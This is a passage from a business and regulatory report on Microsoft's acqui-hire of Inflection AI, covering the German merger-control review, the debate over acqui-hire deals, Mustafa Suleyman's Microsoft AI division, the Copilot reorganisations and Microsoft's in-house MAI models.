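After the Commission dropped out, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's Federal Cartel Office, had to decide whether it could review the deal itself. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders, and announced its decision on 29 November 2024. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring and the licence terms as "a de facto takeover of Inflection by Microsoft". The authority based this finding on the staff and the agreements together, so it left open whether hiring a team without a licence would be enough.

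Inflection's sales were too small for Germany's ordinary turnover test. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the Bundeskartellamt looked at the whole company's turnover, having found that the staff and agreements made up Inflection's entire competitive potential. A second German test covers start-ups with low sales if the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in the country. The deal met the price threshold, but the Bundeskartellamt found that Pi had too few German users and closed the case.

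The CMA had compensated for Pi's small audience by also counting visits to ChatGPT, but Germany's Bundeskartellamt had to consider Inflection's own activities in Germany. The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt both stopped before assessing whether the deal harmed competition, so only the CMA has published a conclusion on that question.

Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, said the case showed that German law can apply to acqui-hires. He has since proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential or future operations in Germany, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. The lower threshold would not have affected this case, but the second change might have. Noerr points out, however, that the second change would make the test less predictable, because companies would have to guess what the authority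 expected a start-up to become.

### Later deals and the argument over acqui-hires

Other technology companies soon made similar deals. In 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Adept and Google hired those of Character.AI. Both deals included a licence, and US enforcers reportedly made inquiries about both. In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Google hired the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf, and Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder. The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it that December, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). It sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek a fine, but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, while The Next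 Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* gives an earlier reported figure of $20 billion. Nvidia has since paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, another AI company, and hired 109 of its staff. No US enforcer is known to have brought a case against any of these deals.

Critics see these deals as mergers under another name. Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the agencies that the practice "appears to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny", and accused the buyers of taking a start-up's best people and technology and abandoning the rest. The FTC and DOJ similarly described deals that leave a company intact but unable to compete. Meador, quoted by Torys, has also raised the concern that a firm might hire talented people mainly to keep them from its rivals.

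The first argument in defence of such deals is that engineers are free to change jobs. The FTC itself championed that freedom when it voted in April 2024 to ban most non-compete clauses, though a court later struck down the ban. Stopping a company from hiring a rival's staff would restrict the employees as well as the company. Competition for scarce experts also raises their pay. Nvidia defended the Groq deal as an example of a system that promotes innovation and rewards entrepreneurs. This argument has some merit, since investors are more willing to fund risky start-ups if they can recover their money when one falls short, as Inflection's investors reportedly did.

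The argument about workers' freedom to change jobs is strong for individuals but much weaker for a deal like Microsoft's, because Microsoft also paid for a licence and a waiver. Regulators can examine that package without restricting where engineers work.

Investors have a better case against a ban than against a duty to report. A ban might leave them with a failing company, but a filing usually delays a deal by 30 days, unless the agencies find a reason to investigate further. A longer investigation can take many months, and a start-up short of money may lose its staff in the meantime. Ferguson has promised faster reviews to address this fear, but companies have little reason to rely on that promise while they believe they don't have to file at all.

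## Microsoft AI, Copilot and Inflection since the deal

While the competition authorities studied the deal, Suleyman and his former Inflection colleagues were working on Microsoft's consumer products. He ran consumer Copilot for two years, and it remained a minor rival to ChatGPT in that time. In March 2026 Nadella gave the product to another executive and had Suleyman focus on building AI models. Inflection shifted its focus from Pi to business customers.

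### What Suleyman took over

In his memo of 19 March 2024, Nadella made Suleyman chief executive of Microsoft AI and an executive vice president, with a seat on Microsoft's senior leadership team. Simonyan, the chief scientist, reported to him, as did two existing Microsoft groups. Mikhail Parakhin's group ran consumer Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and Misha Bilenko's worked on generative AI. Parakhin was reportedly unhappy with the arrangement and soon stepped down, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*. He is now chief technology officer of Shopify.

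Despite his broad title, Suleyman controlled only one of Microsoft's Copilot products, the one that individuals used, mostly for free. Rajesh Jha, who ran Microsoft's office software, kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version sold to businesses for use in programs such as Word and Excel. Nadella left all other organisations as they were, so GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, also stayed outside Suleyman's division. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for AI strategy across the company.

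Nadella also assured employees that OpenAI was still Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership", and that Microsoft would keep building computing infrastructure for OpenAI's models and basing its own products on them.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI). The agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. When Microsoft hired a team known for training foundation models, the agreement limited how large a model that team could train.

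### Consumer Copilot under Suleyman

Suleyman's plans for Copilot resembled what he had wanted Pi to be. He wrote in November 2025 that everyone who wanted one would have an AI companion to help them learn, get things done and feel supported. Microsoft added podcasts, group chats and a spoken feature called Copilot Daily to Copilot, and in 2025 gave Copilot's voice mode an animated character named Mico. The resemblance to Pi supports the CMA's view that Inflection's consumer work continued inside Microsoft.

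Copilot did not become as popular as Microsoft had hoped. When Suleyman arrived, it had less than 5% of UK visits to chatbot websites, according to the CMA. Two years later, GeekWire cited estimates from the web analytics company Statcounter that put Copilot's share of worldwide chatbot use in the low single digits, well behind ChatGPT. The two measures cover different places and aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in either that Copilot gained much ground. Suleyman started far behind, but he also ran Bing and Edge, which Microsoft could use to promote Copilot to a very large audience.

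### The first in-house models

Microsoft AI released its first two models on 28 August 2025, 17 months after the deal. MAI-Voice-1 produces a minute of speech in less than a second on a single processor, and Microsoft was already using it for Copilot Daily and podcasts. MAI-1-preview was the first foundation model the division trained from start to finish. It used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors, according to Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025). Inflection had planned to use more in its own cluster.

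Microsoft AI opened MAI-1-preview to public testing on LMArena, a website where people compare different models' answers, and planned to use it for some text tasks in Copilot. Microsoft AI said it would also keep using models from its partners and from open-source developers. MAI-1-preview was therefore a first step towards replacing OpenAI's models in a few uses, but Copilot still depended on OpenAI.

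By early November 2025, a revised agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) confirms that Microsoft had earlier agreed not to pursue it. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had the best of both arrangements because it could build its own advanced models and still work closely with OpenAI. He described the work as a "self-sufficiency effort" that would take several years.

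On 6 November he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed a more limited version: systems that specialise in particular fields and stay under human control. His main example was a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, of which doctors solve about 20% at best.

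Goldman and Kahn thought superintelligence was for now "better marketing than science" and noted that Meta had already given its AI laboratory a similar name. The revised agreement mattered more than the label because it let Suleyman's division train large models and gave Microsoft a way to depend less on OpenAI.

### The reorganisation of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Nadella merged the consumer and business Copilot teams and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the product. Andreou had spent eight years at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and then worked at Greylock, the firm that incubated Inflection. He joined Microsoft AI in 2025 and led consumer Copilot under Suleyman. With the merger he became an executive vice president reporting directly to Nadella.

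Nadella and Suleyman, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, each explained the change to employees. Nadella's main reason was that AI products were moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks with several steps. Such products have to work across many applications, so he wanted one Copilot system in place of separate consumer and business efforts. He divided it into four parts:

- the Copilot experience, meaning its design, growth and engineering, under Andreou
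- the Copilot platform and the Microsoft 365 applications, which made up two of the parts, under Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna
- AI models, under Suleyman

The five executives also formed a Copilot Leadership Team to keep the products and models in step.

The old arrangement had confused customers. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot. Jha's retirement probably also made the merger easier. Microsoft (2026) had announced his succession on 12 March, five days before the reorganisation, and the executives who had worked for him on the business Copilot began reporting to Nadella.

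Suleyman wrote that the new structure would let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver "world class models" over the next five years. He expected these models to improve Microsoft's products and make them cheaper to run. Andreou would keep a "dotted line", or secondary reporting relationship, to Suleyman, who would stay involved in product strategy.

GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paying users, about 3% of Microsoft 365 users. This is a poor result, but it is weak evidence of Suleyman's performance because Jha had run that product. Consumer Copilot's share of chatbot use is a fairer measure of Suleyman's work, and it was also poor.

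The change looks like a demotion compared with the job Suleyman accepted in 2024. Nadella had announced in the title of his memo that year that Suleyman was joining "to lead Copilot", and now a man who had worked for Suleyman led it. GeekWire described the change as "narrowing the role" of Suleyman. Suleyman said he had come to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". That may have been his ambition, but it was not his job in 2024, when Microsoft's contract with OpenAI ruled out even AGI research.

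Oreskovic instead took the move as a sign that Microsoft was becoming more serious about building its own models, and there is good evidence for this. Microsoft had formed the superintelligence team four months earlier, and in the same month as the reorganisation it recruited several well-known researchers to Suleyman's division. According to GeekWire, they included Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Nadella also wrote that progress on models was "more critical than ever" to the company.

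Both readings are partly right. Suleyman lost authority over a product that had not done well, which is hard to see as anything but a reduction in his power. But the work he kept had become much more important to Microsoft since 2024. Nadella and Suleyman both wrote that they had been planning the change for some time, but this is weak evidence because they would have had reason to write it in either case.

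### Copilot after the merger

Andreou had already shown Nadella how quickly he could work. Early in 2026, his team took about two months to build Copilot Tasks, a tool that acts on a user's behalf. He tested it by having it order a McDonald's cheeseburger to his apartment, according to Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that by June Andreou oversaw 11,000 people and was building a single "super app". He was also cutting surplus versions of Copilot. Herrera wrote that about 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or roughly 20 million, paid for Copilot, and that the free consumer version still trailed far behind ChatGPT.

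Microsoft began combining the consumer and business Copilot apps in the week of 13 August. *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company retired podcasts, group chat, Mico and Deep Research from 18 August. Much of what had made Copilot feel like a companion therefore disappeared within six months of Suleyman giving up the product.

Microsoft released the new Copilot in late September. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, called it a "strategic reset", and Nadella described the aim as "a new OS [operating system] for work". Consumer Copilot had begun as a separate product for individuals, but Microsoft had now folded it into a product mainly for office work. This focus was very different from that of Pi and of the consumer division Suleyman had joined Microsoft to run.

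Within days, Roslansky announced that he would leave Microsoft at the end of 2026, partly because he did not want to move his family from the San Francisco Bay Area to the company's headquarters near Seattle. The leaders of Office and Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, began reporting to Lamanna, and the chief designer of Microsoft 365 began reporting to Andreou. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) noted that Andreou still had a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. Roslansky's departure left four of the five members of the Copilot Leadership Team, with Lamanna responsible for more of the product.

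### Microsoft's models beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic

Lamanna had also done much to end Copilot's dependence on a single supplier. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot had too many bugs and was not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. He proposed that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models, which he later said was "heresy" at the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on a report in The Information, writes that the resulting system now uses software called a router to send each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI.

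Microsoft AI competes for this work mostly on cost. In June 2026 it put MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model for programming, into GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that developers accepted the model's code about 10% more often than code from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it used about 10% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes.

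The division then adapted the same model for spreadsheets. The model trained in a practice version of Excel, where it took actions and checked their results. A grader scored the work, and the training process adjusted the model to earn better scores. Microsoft calls this approach "hill-climbing" because the model improves in small steps on tests drawn from a particular product. According to user feedback, the Excel model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. It can also run on older processors, which makes it much cheaper for Microsoft to offer.

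These results are useful for a company that has to serve AI to hundreds of millions of people, but they do not show that Microsoft can match the best general models. GitHub's comparison was with small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Excel result covers only routine work in one application. Microsoft AI has been closer to the leading models in narrower fields. In June its image model ranked second for editing on Arena, a public leaderboard, and its transcription model ranked third for accuracy on another. By the autumn it was also selling MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, at what its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page calls "a mid-weight price".

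Farhadi argued for this approach in GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), saying that laboratories would now compete more on cost, reliability and specialisation than on benchmark scores. He called a narrow model of equal quality at a fraction of the price "a no-brainer". His team was working with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, on a healthcare model based on the clinic's own data. Asked about AGI, he said he didn't understand what the term meant. Although his team has "superintelligence" in its name, his priorities are much closer to Suleyman's promise of cheaper models for Microsoft's products.

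### Suleyman and the former Inflection team

Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026, according to *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When he founded the Superintelligence team, he said he would lead it himself, but GeekWire's August profile named Farhadi as its head. Farhadi had joined Suleyman's organisation, so the most likely explanation is that Suleyman oversees the division and has handed the daily running of the team to Farhadi.

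Simonyan's position is less clear. He was chief scientist when the superintelligence team began in November 2025, but the memos of March 2026 and GeekWire's account of the team that August do not mention him. These omissions are not enough to conclude that he has left. The other former Inflection employees are even harder to trace because Nadella's original memo named only Suleyman and Simonyan. Whether the group is still together matters a good deal because the CMA treated the Inflection team as the main part of what Microsoft acquired.

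Suleyman has used his post to argue for caution. In September 2026 he called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety by disclosing their models' abilities to "responsible third parties", but he would not tell Herrera whether Microsoft would join a safety pact (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). On the same day Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment. The 37-page code is meant to keep people in control of the company's models and to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman's position on AI that improves itself is less clear. He said in 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing it "and we should" (Axios, 2025, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*), but a year later he called it a dangerous capability (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really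 nervous*).

### Inflection without its founders

Sean White, Inflection's new chief executive, had to build an almost new business selling custom models to companies, without the people who had made Inflection's technology. The larger line of credit and temporary help from Microsoft's engineers gave him some time.

Pi soon became less important to Inflection. In August 2024, the company announced limits on free use of Pi. This made sense because each free conversation cost money to run and Inflection now hoped to rely on business customers, but it also made Pi less likely to catch up with its larger rivals.

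White's harder problem was that Inflection's technology was ageing. Its last model before the deal dated from the time of GPT-4, and by July 2026 Microsoft was comparing its own models with GPT-5.6. To keep selling competitive models, Inflection would have had to adapt other companies' models or train new ones, which its founders had thought would cost another $2 billion. As a private company, Inflection does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue its business customers now bring in.
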